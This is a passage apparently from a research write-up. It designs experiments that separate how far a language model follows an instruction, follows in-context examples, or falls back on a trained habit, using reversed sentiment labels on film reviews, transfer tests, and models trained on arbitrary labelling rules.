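The experimenter then repeats the four combinations with different numbers of examples. *E* should grow with that number, while *I* and *H* should stay about the same. The experimenter also pads some conversations with unrelated turns to test whether distance alone lowers *I*, and repeats the instruction just before the final question to test whether this restores it. The instruction should define the rule in full, for instance "write 'negative' for favourable reviews and 'positive' for unfavourable ones", and state whether it overrides the examples. The experimenter needs to test several wordings because the results for the 9B model depended so much on wording.

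Before the main test, the model has to show that it can both judge the reviews and reverse a label it is given. After the test, a correction in the conversation is used to check whether the model failed because it misunderstood what the user wanted. Another version of the test lets the model reason before answering, to check whether it failed because it had to answer immediately.

The last step is to test transfer. The experimenter estimates *I*, *E* and *H* on film reviews and uses them to predict results on tasks with a different subject and form of answer, such as sorting news stories or translating sentences. If the predictions fail, the estimates apply only to film reviews. The tests should also include unrelated questions after the flipped reviews, with no request to reverse anything. A model that begins to give wrong answers to simple sums has learned something broader than a new labelling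 rule, as Llama did when facts about one man's life changed its answers on other subjects.

An experimenter who can train the model can also create the habit. They could train several copies of the model for different amounts of time on an arbitrary labelling rule, then test each copy on the four combinations. *H* should rise with the amount of training. If *I* stays the same across the copies, a later switch in the more heavily trained ones reflects a stronger habit. If *I* falls, the training has also made the instruction less effective.
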